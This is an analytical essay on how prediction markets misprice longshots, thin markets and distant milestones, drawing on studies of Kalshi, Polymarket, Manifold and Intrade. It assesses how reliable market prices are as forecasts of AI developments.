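Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers or Takers*, analysed Kalshi's trades from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They kept contracts that had been open for at least a day and had at least $1,000 in trading. They recorded each contract's closing price and, where they could, its price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier. They report more than 300,000 contracts, but that total counts each of these prices and both sides of each trade separately. The data cover 46,282 Yes contracts in 12,403 events.

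Contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average, including taker fees. The losses shrank as the price rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned small gains. These gains were statistically significant above 70 cents, even after fees.

Across all prices, the average contract returned about −20% before fees. The average can be negative even though one trader's loss is another's gain, because it weights a 5-cent contract as heavily as a 95-cent one. If a contract at 5 cents wins 3% of the time, its buyer loses 40% on average and the person who paid 95 cents for the other side gains 2%. The two returns average −19%, even though the first trader loses the same 2 cents on average that the second gains.

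Takers' average return was −31.5%, compared with −9.6% for makers, partly because makers got better prices and paid no fees during this period. A taker's fee was about 7% of p × (1 − p), where p is the contract's price in dollars. This comes to a third of a cent at both 5 cents and 95 cents, which added nearly 7% to the cost of a 5-cent contract but less than 0.4% to the cost of a 95-cent one.

Makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so fees and impatience can't explain the whole bias. To account for the rest, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which each trader has her own estimate of the probability and chooses the bet that she expects to be most profitable. Traders with extreme estimates accept existing offers. Those with moderate estimates post their own offers and risk that nobody will accept them. If the true probability is π, the average estimate is

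π + β(0.5 − π).

The average estimate is correct when β is 0 and moves towards 50% when β is above 0. The model matched the data well with β at 0.09, which puts the average estimate of a 5% event at about 9% and that of a 95% event at about 91%. The estimates also had to vary, with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. The best fits all had β between 0.06 and 0.12. With β at 0, makers should have profited at every price and made their highest returns on the cheapest contracts, the opposite of what happened.

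A small average misjudgement can therefore produce very large losses. Bürgi and colleagues treat it as a common human tendency to overestimate unlikely events. But the formula gives the same average if 91% of traders know the true probability and the other 9% say 50% to everything, so we can't tell from the fit alone whether most traders are slightly wrong or a few know nothing. Bürgi and colleagues also chose the model's values to match the returns, which makes a good match weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

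Other traders could profit by buying favourites, and makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average. That is attractive for a contract that settles within days, but risky, because the standard deviation of the return on a single contract was 33%. A trader could spread the risk over many contracts, though the small amounts on offer limit how much she can invest. Bürgi and colleagues also suggest that traders may not have known about the bias before anyone published evidence of it.

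### How the averaging changes the result on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied 588 million Polymarket trades and calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had kept it until settlement. They did not subtract fees. On Polymarket, an "event" is a heading that groups related contracts, such as the candidates in an election, and the results depend on whether events, contracts or dollars count equally:

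| Weighting | Longshots (below 10 cents) | 95% interval | Favourites (90 cents and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

A small example shows how the first and last rows can have opposite signs. Suppose one event has a single contract, on which longshot buyers gain 20%, and another has ten contracts, on which they lose 10% each. The average return is −7% across contracts but +5% across events. On Polymarket, events with many contracts tended to have lower longshot returns. Giving every event the same weight reduced their influence, which accounts for nearly all of the change from −6.3% to +4.1%.

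The loss per dollar is so large because events that attracted more longshot money also had worse returns. Without the ten largest events, the loss falls from 19.3% to 10.6%. The interval in the table includes zero, so the overall loss per dollar could be due to chance, although the gain on favourites almost certainly isn't.

The loss per contract has a narrower interval but is also sensitive to which contracts are included. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe kept only contracts due to close at least 30 days before their data end on 29 March 2026, the average return on longshots rose from −6.3% to +2.0%. With a 90-day gap, it was +30.7%. A contract that costs 1 cent and wins returns 9,900%, so a small change in the sample can shift an equally weighted average a lot. The return per dollar stayed negative in both cases, between −22% and −25%.

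The 60% loss on Kalshi does not show that its prices are several times as biased as Polymarket's, because the figure includes fees, gives equal weight to prices from different days, and covers a different mix of subjects. The method of buying also affected losses on Polymarket, where longshot buyers who accepted a seller's offer lost 31.2% on the average contract, while those who posted their own offers lost 3.5%.

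The errors in probability were much smaller than these returns suggest. Polymarket's longshot buyers paid 1.17 cents per contract on average, and the contracts paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, which works out to the loss of about 19% (0.23 divided by 1.17). The larger errors were in the middle of the price range. When every contract counted equally, those bought at 35 to 40 cents won about 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents won about 7.3 points more often. These mid-range errors matter more to someone who only wants a forecast than a large percentage loss on a one-cent contract.

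This pattern only partly fits the misjudgement explanation. As that explanation predicts, prices were too low above 50 cents and too high across most of the range below it, but the errors were smallest near $0 and $1, where it predicts the largest errors. The evidence for Ottaviani and Sørensen's explanation is also mixed. On Polymarket, longshot losses were largest, at 28.7%, in the contracts with the most previous trading, as one would expect if more informed bettors strengthened the bias. On Kalshi, however, Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest bias in the fifth of contracts with the least trading and no clear pattern among the rest.

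### The nearest estimate for AI

The returns on longshots also vary by subject:

| Polymarket category | Return when contracts count equally | Return when dollars count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% |
| Tech | −20.7% | −18.9% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |

The bias is clearest in Politics and Crypto, where losses are statistically significant under both weightings. Sports has none, which is hard to explain if people misjudge small chances on every subject. Perhaps bookmakers' odds give sports traders a reliable price for comparison, which traders on technology contracts seldom have.

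AI contracts fall within Tech, so that category's figures are the most relevant. Longshots in Tech returned −20.7% when every contract counted equally (95% interval −35.7% to −5.6%) and −18.9% when every dollar counted equally (−42.3% to +4.5%, which includes zero). Favourites in Tech gained 0.82% and 0.85% under the two weightings, and both intervals were above zero. The average Tech contract therefore shows the bias, but the evidence is weaker for the average dollar.

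If the 20.7% loss applied to a Tech contract priced at 5 cents, the true chance would be about 4%, with an interval of 3.2% to 4.7%. A favourite at 95 cents would have a true chance of about 95.8%. These conversions are rough because each estimate is an average over a range of prices, but they suggest that the bias would change a forecast very little, even though it would cost a gambler a good deal of money.

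Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Tech category covers more than AI, and they give no separate estimate for AI contracts. Their Tech returns come from 3,656 contracts that had settled by the end of March 2026, so they include contracts on whether AGI will arrive before 2030 only if those settled early. Bürgi and colleagues don't give an AI estimate for Kalshi either, since they have no technology category and presumably put AI contracts under "Other".

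In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) compared subjects across 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, but also put Polymarket's technology launches under "Other". His results show that applying an estimate from one subject to another is risky. Kalshi contracts that traded at 75 cents won about 89% of the time on politics and about 69% on the weather. Political prices were too close to 50%, while weather prices were too far from 50% in the last two days before settlement. A correction based on politics would therefore have made the weather forecasts worse.

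A single figure for one subject can also be misleading. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that averaging all the contracts on a day's highest temperature can hide opposite errors in the cheap and expensive ones. The same could happen with Tech, which combines long lists of companies with single yes-or-no questions.

### Lists of companies and dates

Many AI questions come as lists, such as the companies that might lead Arena or the years by which OpenAI might announce AGI. Because only one company can win, a long list of companies consists mostly of longshots, and several may have almost no chance. In these studies, sellers on Kalshi could not offer a price below 1 cent. Anyone who paid that for a company with a 0.1% chance would lose 90% of their money on average.

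Prices on a list of possible winners can add up to exactly $1 and still be biased. If exactly one company will win, a set of Yes contracts, one on each company, is worth $1. On many Polymarket lists, a trader can exchange $1 for a Yes contract on each possible answer and sell the set for a profit if the prices add up to more. But suppose one company has an 80% chance and ten others have 2% each. If the favourite costs 70 cents and each of the others costs 3, the total is $1, yet buyers of the longshots lose a third of their money on average and buyers of the favourite gain 14%. Selling the whole set earns nothing, so a trader must know which prices are wrong to profit.

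This may be one reason the option to create whole sets hasn't removed the bias. Longshot bets lost 25.8% per dollar in Polymarket events that allow it and 9.8% in those that don't. The two groups of events also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the option makes the bias worse.

The length of the list seems to matter, but returns don't fall steadily as it grows. On average, longshots lost 2.3% when they were the only contract under their event heading, gained 39.5% in lists of two to five, and lost 34.2% in lists of 26 or more. Longshots in longer lists still had lower returns after Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe adjusted for subject, price, trading volume and other differences. This is only an association, so adding names to a list might not by itself make its longshots more expensive.

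In a list, it also matters whether a cheap bet is on Yes or on No. Jonathan Becker's 2026 work on Kalshi separates traders' gains and losses by this choice, and Bürgi and colleagues' results show why it is worth doing. They fitted a straight line to the average profit on Yes contracts at each price. Because a Yes contract at 95 cents is the other side of a No contract at 5 cents, the line gives an approximate return for both kinds of longshot:

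| Type of question on Kalshi | Yes bought at 5 cents | No bought at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| One contract only | −7% | −74% |
| List in which several answers can win | −33% | −32% |
| List of named answers, of which one can win | −36% | about 0% |
| All contracts | −31% | −30% |

These returns are before fees, and the −7% figure could easily be due to chance. The third row includes questions such as who will win an Oscar, and a question about which company will lead Arena has the same form. For the lists in that row, Yes contracts were overpriced by about 1.8 cents at a price of 5 cents, by 0.9 cents at 50, and hardly at all at 95. Kalshi's contracts on particular people and companies show excess optimism about Yes, which would produce the same pattern. Readers of a leaderboard market should therefore be more suspicious of the prices of low-priced companies than of the favourite's price.

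Kalshi's overall bias seemed to weaken in 2025, but cheap Yes contracts did not become better value. The same calculation suggests that a 5-cent Yes contract was overpriced by about 1.6 cents in 2024 and 1.7 cents in early 2025. Over the same period, a 95-cent Yes contract went from being underpriced by 2.8 cents to being almost correctly priced. Kalshi began to take bets on sport in early 2025, so a different mix of contracts may account for some of the change.

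A list of dates by which AGI might arrive belongs in the second row, because an announcement in 2027 would settle both "before 2028" and "before 2030" as Yes. If the same bias applied, the nearest dates would look slightly more likely than they are, and any distant date with a high price would look slightly less likely. But Bürgi and colleagues used prices from the last ten days before a market closed, and the bias changes with the time left, so their estimates are a poor guide to contracts with years to run.

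### Whether beginners cause the bias

It would be natural to blame all this on newcomers who buy cheap contracts for fun. To test the idea, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked Polymarket accounts each month by how much they had spent, how many months they had been active, how many contracts they had traded and how long ago they had started. They then divided the accounts into five equal groups:

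| Experience | Return per dollar on longshots |
|---|---|
| Least | −38.3% |
| Second | −44.1% |
| Third | −23.7% |
| Fourth | −22.3% |
| Most | −21.6% |

Beginners did worse, but all five groups lost money, and each group's losses were statistically significant. By dollar value, the most experienced accounts made 58% of the longshot purchases with no recorded later sale and took 58% of the losses on them. Removing all the beginners would therefore leave most of the longshot losses in place.

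Experienced accounts gained little from picking better trades within a market. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe compared purchases in the same contract, in the same week and within a cent of the same price. The most experienced group's purchases did only 0.8 percentage points better than the average purchase. Most of the group's apparent advantage over beginners came from trading in different contracts, at different times or at different prices.

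Experience here means activity and time on the site, not knowledge of the subject. The results show that practice at trading doesn't prevent losses on longshots, but we can't tell from them whether AI researchers would have avoided those losses on AI contracts.

The taste-for-risk explanation can be checked in a similar way, by looking for accounts that keep buying longshots. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe picked out the tenth of accounts whose spending over six months was most tilted towards longshots, given their size and the subjects they traded. These accounts made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, and 30.4% of them were still in the top tenth six months later. But they lost 22.0% of the money they spent on longshots, about the same as the 20.3% that everyone else lost. Some people do seem to like longshots, but other buyers bear most of the losses. This fits better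 with the idea that different people are too optimistic about different contracts.

Some buyers may not care whether a longshot wins, because they plan to sell it first. Longshot purchases by accounts that later sold some of the same contract would have roughly broken even if held to settlement, while purchases with no recorded later sale lost 53.3%. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a contract that has risen is easier to sell than one that has become nearly worthless.

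Prices after the purchase also support this. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe followed one set of longshots that makers had bought. These contracts traded 7% above their purchase price an hour later and nearly 7% above it a day later, but at settlement they had lost 36%. The buyers couldn't necessarily have sold at those later prices, but an experienced trader might knowingly buy an overpriced longshot if she expects someone else to pay more for it tomorrow.

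## Markets with few traders and little money

Bürgi and colleagues measured the bias on Kalshi only in contracts with at least $1,000 of trading. Many markets on AI questions are much smaller, especially on Manifold. A thin market has so few traders or so little money that one modest bet moves the price, and a mistaken bet may go uncorrected for a long time.

### Traders, money and price impact

For anyone relying on a forecast, the most important measure is price impact, which is how far a bet of a given size moves the price. The number of traders and the trading volume are easier to find, but they are poor indicators of price impact.

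Polymarket's FrontierMath contract has drawn 189 traders, but we can't tell from that number or from the trading volume how far the next bet would move the price. Volume includes the same dollar every time it changes hands, and most of the earlier traders may have left. If sellers are offering 100 contracts at 30 cents and the next ones at 40 cents, anyone who spends more than $30 raises the price by ten percentage points, whether past volume was $5,000 or $1 million.

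In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) recorded all three measures in two sets of Manifold markets. One set used mana, the site's play money, which traders could convert into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. The other used Sweepcash, which traders could exchange for dollars.

| Average market | Traders | Volume | Cost of moving the price |
|---|---|---|---|
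| Mana | 27 | about $19 | at most $2 for 5 points |
| Sweepcash | 14 | about $176 | about $16 for 4 points |

The $2 limit exists because Rasooly and Rozzi left out mana markets that would have cost more to move. Even so, the Sweepcash markets had half as many traders as the mana markets and cost about eight times as much to move.

A large price impact also helps, because it lets the first informed trader correct the price with little money. In an order book, she may find nobody to trade with. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, in which markets with an automated market maker were more accurate than order books. The difference was particularly large when a question had few traders or had just opened.

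### What it costs to undo a bad bet

Suppose a market asks whether an AI will reach a certain benchmark score by December. It opened at 50%, with 900 YES and 900 NO shares in the pool. Informed traders have since brought it down to 10%, which is correct. The pool now holds 2,700 YES and 300 NO shares, because the program keeps their product at 810,000.

1. An excited reader spends $150 on YES and receives 1,050 shares, which leaves the pool with 1,800 YES and 450 NO.
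2. The price is now 450/2,250, or 20%. He has paid about 14 cents each for shares worth 10, so he loses $45 on average.
3. A specialist who knows that 10% is right can earn that $45 by buying NO until the price is back at 10%. This costs her $900. She makes $150 if the AI falls short and loses the whole $900 if it succeeds.

Undoing the bet therefore takes six times as much money as making it. The specialist would probably stop before fully undoing it, because her first $342 brings the price down to 15% and earns about $30 on average, while the remaining $558 would add less than $15.

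If the same amounts were in mana, at 100 to the dollar, she would risk $9 to earn an average of 45 cents. Manifold's *Calibration* argues that experts who knew better than the markets could make a lot of money by correcting them, but they could make only a little in a market this small.

### Random bets on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether other traders reverse uninformed bets. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 mana markets to three groups. They bought YES in the first group until the price rose by five points, bought NO in the second until it fell by five points, and did nothing in the third. Because the direction of each bet was random, the bets contained no information, and other traders had good reason to reverse them.

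| Time after the bets | Gap between the YES and NO groups | Share of the effect gone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | – |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of the gap remained after two months. By then 46 of the markets had resolved, and the gap in the other 771 was 5.9 points. AI was the most common subject, with 103 markets, so the study comes closer to direct evidence on AI than most studies of prediction markets do. But Rasooly and Rozzi give no separate result for those 103 markets, and every market in the sample had to resolve by the end of 2025.

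Prices recovered faster in busier markets. After a week, 33% of the bet's effect on the price had faded in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. In markets where someone had traded in the day before the bet, 51% had faded, compared with 19% in the others. Where Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another forecast to check against, 47% had faded, compared with 23% elsewhere.

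Only the difference by recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the difference by number of traders comes close. The difference by total volume, 31% against 19%, could well be due to chance. Busy markets may also differ from quiet ones in other ways, such as subject.

Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations suggest why the recovery was incomplete. They gave 11 cautious traders 100 units of money each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 100%. After an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55%, these traders reversed only about 40% of the move. With 61 traders they reversed 82%, partly because the larger group had more money. When the 11 traders moved their estimates most of the way towards the market price, they reversed only 16%. People who know little about AI have good reason to trust the price, but if most traders do so, a mistaken bet changes their beliefs and few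 of them trade against it.

Colin Camerer found much faster recovery in an earlier experiment at racetracks, where the effect of his bets seemed to disappear within about 20 minutes. He cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, which helps explain the difference. Rasooly and Rozzi add that horse races are repeated, so bettors may broadly agree on what the odds should be. An AI milestone happens once, so traders are less likely to agree on its chances.

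The lasting errors were small. An average gap of 5.6 points means each group was off by about 2.8 points, which adds less than 0.001 to the expected Brier score. Larger errors might not last as long, because a sudden jump to an implausible price would attract attention. However, Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet in each market, and a determined manipulator could keep betting.

Real money made no clear difference to how much of an artificial price change faded. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 real-money (Sweepcash) markets, up in some and down in others. Six days later, the gap between the two groups had shrunk from 8 points to 4.6. Among markets with recent trading, about as much of the effect disappeared with play money (mana) as with real money. They expect a move of the same size to last longer in very large markets, because it would cost more to reverse and other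 traders might assume that anyone betting so much knew something, but nobody has tested this.

### The pull of the opening price

A new market's opening price often contains no information. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, reconstructed the price histories of thousands of Manifold markets. Their main comparison group was 6,272 markets on outside events, such as elections, sport and technology releases. About 90% of these opened at Manifold's default of 50%, but only 42% resolved YES.

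Traders closed the gap slowly. In markets that lasted at least a week, prices were still 6.5 points too high on average after seven days, but only 1.3 points too high a week before trading ended. Across the whole group, the final prices were 0.9 points too high, which is good calibration.

In the earlier example, traders had to spend $1,800 on NO to bring the price from 50% down to 10%. If they had only $500 between them, the price would have stopped at about 29%, even if they all knew the right answer was 10%. An unlikely milestone can therefore look too likely simply because too few people have bet against it.

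The 2026 post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares market prices with outcomes and reports a similar pattern. Prices were about 8 points too high three days after a market opened, 6 points too high at its midpoint and 1 point too high three days before it resolved.

Those early figures are probably exaggerated, because the author dropped every market that resolved within a week of opening. A market on whether something will happen by December can resolve YES as soon as it happens, but usually can't resolve NO until December. Dropping the quick resolutions therefore removes mostly YES outcomes, which makes the remaining prices look too high. When a commenter objected that this selection used information nobody had at the time of the forecast, the author agreed and said he would return the post to draft. Much of the error may also come from a set of 6,082 markets on New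 Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which resolved YES.

The post also compares subjects with a skill score, which is 0 for a forecaster who always gives the subject's average rate of YES and 1 for perfect foresight. The 4,215 markets tagged AI scored 0.17 three days after opening and 0.64 three days before resolution. Markets on American politics scored 0.25 and 0.67 at the same points. The early AI prices were only slightly better than forecasting 32%, the share of AI markets that resolved YES, for every question. These scores come from the same flawed selection, so the comparison between subjects is more useful than the exact values.

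### When one person has most of the information

Chen and colleagues focused on 6,150 markets in which 1,660 people asked about their own futures, for example whether they would finish a piece of writing by Friday. The final prices of these personal markets averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% resolved YES. That made the prices 4.4 points too high on average, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events. The error was largest where the outcome seemed uncertain, with personal markets priced between 20% and 80% at the end resolving YES 9.4 points less often than their prices implied.

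Since 95% of personal markets opened at 50%, the error did not come from optimistic starting prices. It appeared once other people began to trade. During the first day, these traders lowered the prices of outside events by 4.5 points on average, but those of personal markets by only 0.8 points, excluding markets about something unwelcome, such as falling ill. The error therefore arose largely because traders did not move the price away from 50%. Compared with outside events at the same price, personal markets were 2.4 points too high after a day and 5.3 points too high a week before trading ended.

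In personal markets, trades by the person whose goal it was accounted for 38% of the total price movement towards the eventual outcome, and nearly half of that contribution came on the last day. People who opened markets on outside events accounted for only 9%. Other traders did most of the correcting in both groups, but they moved prices 18.7 points towards the right answer in personal markets, compared with 34.0 points in markets on outside events. Traders who had previously interacted on Manifold with the person whose goal it was did no better than strangers.

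Chen and colleagues tried to correct prices on personal goals, which seemed predictably too high. They fitted a correction to markets that had resolved before 2025 and applied it to later ones. The Brier score improved by only 1.5%, from 0.141 to 0.139, and the improvement could be due to chance.

The correction achieved so little because calibration was a minor part of the problem. Across all the markets, the Brier score was 0.105 for personal goals and 0.049 for outside events. Of the 0.056 difference, worse calibration accounts for about 0.003 and worse discrimination for about 0.049. Personal markets priced at 50% resolved YES about 39% of the time, so lowering them all to 39% would fix their calibration but would not help distinguish the people who were going to succeed from those who were not.

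AI milestones on Manifold would normally count as outside events in this study, so 0.9 points is a better guess than 4.4 for the average error in their final prices. But some AI contracts look more like personal markets. For example, OpenAI controls the outcome of Kalshi's contract on when the company will announce AGI, and staff at any laboratory may know an unreleased model's benchmark scores.

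These people may be less willing to trade than someone with a writing deadline, because an employer might forbid it or they might fear exposure. In personal markets where the person never traded, the final price was 5.7 points more optimistic than in comparable markets on outside events, compared with 3.5 points across all personal markets. However, knowledge about AI is usually less concentrated than knowledge about one person's habits, because a laboratory has many employees, its competitors can judge what is feasible, and outsiders can test its released models. The most relevant lesson from the failed correction may be that even if AI prices were known to be a few points too high, lowering them all would not reveal which milestones a laboratory was about to reach.

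### How many traders are enough

Christiansen (2007) gives the most specific answer in *Prediction Markets*. He ran play-money markets on rowing races in 2006 and concluded that those with 16 or more traders were well calibrated. In smaller markets, favourites won more often than their prices implied.

As on Manifold, the starting prices contributed a lot to this. Christiansen's software gave every crew in a race the same opening price, so in a race with ten crews, each began at $10 on a $100 scale. Only five people traded, once each, and the highest price reached was $18.16. The resulting pattern resembles the favourite–longshot bias, but it can arise even if nobody misjudges a crew's chances or enjoys gambling.

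Prices in small markets also had trouble recovering from eccentric bets. In one race's market, which had seven traders, the first purchase raised a crew's price from $6.25 to $68.75, and the next twelve trades did not undo the increase. In a larger market, with 89 traders, someone raised a crew's price from near zero to $75, and other trades brought it back to zero within an hour.

The figure of 16 traders rests on very little data. Christiansen had 38 usable markets, which he grouped by number of traders, with seven to twelve markets in each group. In the group with more than 20 traders, calibration looked poor because of a single upset, in which illness forced out a crew priced at $95. His traders were also unusually well informed. Nearly all were active rowers, and many bet on races they were competing in. Sixteen people who have only read news reports about AI might not do as well.

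Manifold's *Track Record and Accuracy* cites Christiansen's result and adds that calibration on its markets stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. Manifold has an interest in showing that small markets work, and it says it had not yet analysed the effect of liquidity. The finding also concerns only calibration, which is a weak test on its own.

In the 2026 post on Manifold's calibration, most of the improvement in accuracy came with the first 1,000 mana of trading, and accuracy did not improve further above 10,000. But the volume figures cover a market's whole life, including trades made after the forecast being scored. Close contests and surprising news attract trading, so some high-volume markets may have been hard to predict from the start.

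In larger samples, errors persist even in markets with well over 16 traders. When Chen and colleagues kept only markets with at least 15 traders besides the creator, final prices on personal goals were still 2.3 points more optimistic than those on outside events. In the quarter of Rasooly and Rozzi's mana markets with the most traders (56 on average), 63% of a random bet's effect remained after a week.

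The number of traders in a market is also a poor guide to how skilled they are. If the 3% or so of Polymarket accounts that Gomez-Cram and colleagues classed as skilled were spread at random, a market with 16 traders would have a 61% chance of containing none of them. A market with 189, like the FrontierMath contract, would almost certainly contain at least one, and between five and six on average. But skilled traders choose their markets, and they may well avoid those with little money to win.

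## Milestones years away: tied-up money and disputed wording

Skilled traders may also avoid a market because it will take years to pay out. Someone who bets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 may have to leave her money on the exchange until then, instead of earning interest on it or using it for other bets. So even if she sees that a price is wrong, she may have no reason to correct it.

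### How far the price can stray

Suppose a milestone has a true chance of 2%, its contract settles in four years, and a bank pays 4% a year. The exchange pays no interest and charges no fees. An informed trader who cares only about her average return would reason as follows:

1. A dollar in the bank grows to 1.04⁴ = $1.17 in four years.
2. A Yes contract pays 2 cents on average, so it beats the bank only if it costs less than 2/1.17 = 1.7 cents.
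3. A No contract pays 98 cents on average, so it beats the bank only if it costs less than 98/1.17 = 83.8 cents. Buying No at that price is equivalent to selling Yes at 16.2 cents.

She has no reason to trade at any price between 1.7 and 16.2 cents. At 10 cents, Yes costs five times what it should, but if she spends $900 on 1,000 No contracts, she can expect $980 after four years, a return of 2.2% a year. The same $900 in the bank would grow to $1,053 without any risk.

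In general, if the true probability is q and a dollar in the bank grows to B dollars by settlement, the informed trader stays out when the price is between

q/B and 1 − (1 − q)/B.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the same result in terms of beliefs. At a price of p, everyone whose estimate lies between 1 − (1 − p)B and pB stays out of the market. At 4% interest, the bands of prices that an informed trader would leave alone are:

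| Time to settlement | True chance 2% | True chance 50% | True chance 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0–3.0 cents | 49.5–50.5 cents | 97.0–98.0 cents |
| 1 year | 1.9–5.8 cents | 48.1–51.9 cents | 94.2–98.1 cents |
| 4 years | 1.7–16.2 cents | 42.7–57.3 cents | 83.8–98.3 cents |
| 10 years | 1.4–33.8 cents | 33.8–66.2 cents | 66.2–98.6 cents |

For a given wait, the band is equally wide at every probability. With four years to go, it is 14.5 cents wide. For an event with a 50% chance, half of the band lies above the true value, but for an event with a 2% chance, nearly all of it does. Longshots can therefore stay overpriced by much more than they can stay underpriced, and the reverse is true of favourites.

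Even someone certain that the milestone won't happen would pay no more than 85.5 cents for a No contract that settles in four years. The Yes buyer must put up the rest of the dollar, at least 14.5 cents, and would do that only if she thought the milestone had at least a 17% chance. If everyone traded only for the return at settlement, the price of a distant milestone would therefore depend on the traders who thought it most likely, and there would be no trades if nobody thought it likely enough to buy Yes.

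### Resale, interest and fees

A trader doesn't have to wait four years if she can sell to someone else. If she buys No at 90 cents and the price of Yes falls from 10 cents to 5 within a year, she can sell her No contracts at 95 cents and earn 5.6%. To earn more than bank interest over that year, she needs Yes to fall below 6.4 cents. She must therefore predict what other traders will do, as well as whether the milestone will happen. When Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets on Manifold, more than half of the resulting price change remained after two months, which suggests that she could wait a long time for other traders to correct a price.

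People who already own Yes contracts have a different incentive, because selling frees their money. An owner who decides the chance is only 2% should accept any offer above 1.7 cents. Such sales can push the price down inside the band, but only until these owners run out of contracts.

The band also narrows as settlement approaches. If the true chance stayed at 2% throughout, the top of the band would fall from 16.2 cents with four years left to 12.9 with three, 9.4 with two and 5.8 with one. A price that followed the top of the band down would make traders seem to be losing confidence that the milestone would be reached, even if they had learned nothing about AI.

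An exchange can narrow the band by paying interest on open bets. In December 2026 Kalshi was paying American customers 3.5% a year on both cash and open positions, valued at their last traded prices, if their average monthly balance was at least $250. For a trader whose bank pays 4%, this narrows the four-year band for a 2% event to a range of about 2.0 to 4.0 cents. She can't count on that rate for the full four years, because Kalshi can change it at any time. It was 4.05% when the scheme launched.

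Interest at the bank's rate doesn't fully compensate good traders, because they can earn more elsewhere. Page and Clemen point out that someone who makes 2% per trade earns a bit more than 10% after five trades. A trader who could make 10% a year on other contracts wouldn't bet against our 2% event until Yes reached about 33 cents if the exchange paid no interest, or about 25 cents if it paid Kalshi's rate. The traders best able to correct the prices of distant events may therefore be the least willing to tie up money in them. Intrade, an exchange that Page and Clemen studied, paid interest on balances above $20,000, yet its prices were more biased for distant events than for near ones.

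Polymarket has a narrower scheme, which in March 2026 offered 4% a year on positions in 13 selected events "to keep long-term pricing accurate". These included the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027, but none were about AI. On those terms, a trader in a four-year AI contract would face the whole band from 1.7 to 16.2 cents.

Fees make much less difference. With Kalshi's interest included, the taker fee that Bürgi and colleagues describe raises the top of the band from about 4.0 cents to 4.3. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* used a fee of 5% of p × (1 − p) for each contract. The same fee on a Polymarket contract about AI would raise the top of its band from 16.2 cents to 16.9. Polymarket charges no fee on some markets, including geopolitical ones.

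### Whether distant prices are in fact worse

The band shows how large an error a patient, informed trader would tolerate, but prices may not contain such errors. Several studies have compared prices at different times before settlement, but none reports separate results for technology or AI, and there is very little evidence on waits of several years.

Page and Clemen analysed 512,612 trades in 1,787 Intrade markets that opened between 2002 and 2007. About 60% of these markets were on sport, and most of the others on politics, finance or entertainment. To stop a few popular subjects from dominating the results, they drew ten trades at random from each group of related markets, such as all the candidates for one office.

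Contracts that traded at 20 cents won 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents won 87.4% of the time. The errors were larger for political contracts, which won 10.9% of the time at 20 cents and 92.8% at 80 cents. Prices were less accurate when more than 100 days remained, and the effect of time was still statistically significant after Page and Clemen controlled for subject and trading volume.

Bank interest is too low to explain errors of this size. The average market lasted 205 days. If an event had a 15.3% chance, an informed trader would leave its contract at 20 cents for that long only if she wanted a return of at least 11% a year. If it had an 87.4% chance, she would leave the contract at 80 cents only if she wanted at least 17%. Page and Clemen reached a similar conclusion by testing a simple strategy on the later half of their markets. Buying every contract above 50 cents and selling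 every one below returned 9.55% on average, but a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing. Some gamblers may be that impatient, since a year-long bet keeps them from betting the same money repeatedly.

If waiting were the main cause of the errors, the largest distortions should have been near $0 and $1, but prices there were fairly accurate. People also traded at prices where, in the model, nobody would. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders enjoyed the bet or wanted to influence the price others saw. They also accept that prices might improve over time just because more information becomes available.

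Le's study of Kalshi and Polymarket gives another reason to doubt that waiting is the main cause. He measured calibration with a slope, b. If a price implies certain odds, the estimated true odds are those odds raised to the power b, ignoring any general tendency for Yes to win too often or too rarely. A slope of 1 means good calibration, and a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%. The average slope on Kalshi rose from 0.99 in the last hour of trading to 1.32 when more than a month remained, but subjects differed widely:

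| Kalshi subject | Slope in the last hour | Slope more than a month ahead | Implied chance of a 10-cent contract more than a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.74 | 2% |
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.73 | 2% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.37 | 5% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.36 | 5% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.20 | 7% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.96 | 11% |

Waiting for settlement costs a trader the same whatever the subject, so it can't by itself explain why events priced at 10 cents happened about 2% of the time in politics and 11% in entertainment. The cost is also too small, since at 4% interest an informed trader would leave an event with a 2% chance priced at 10 cents only if settlement were more than two years away.

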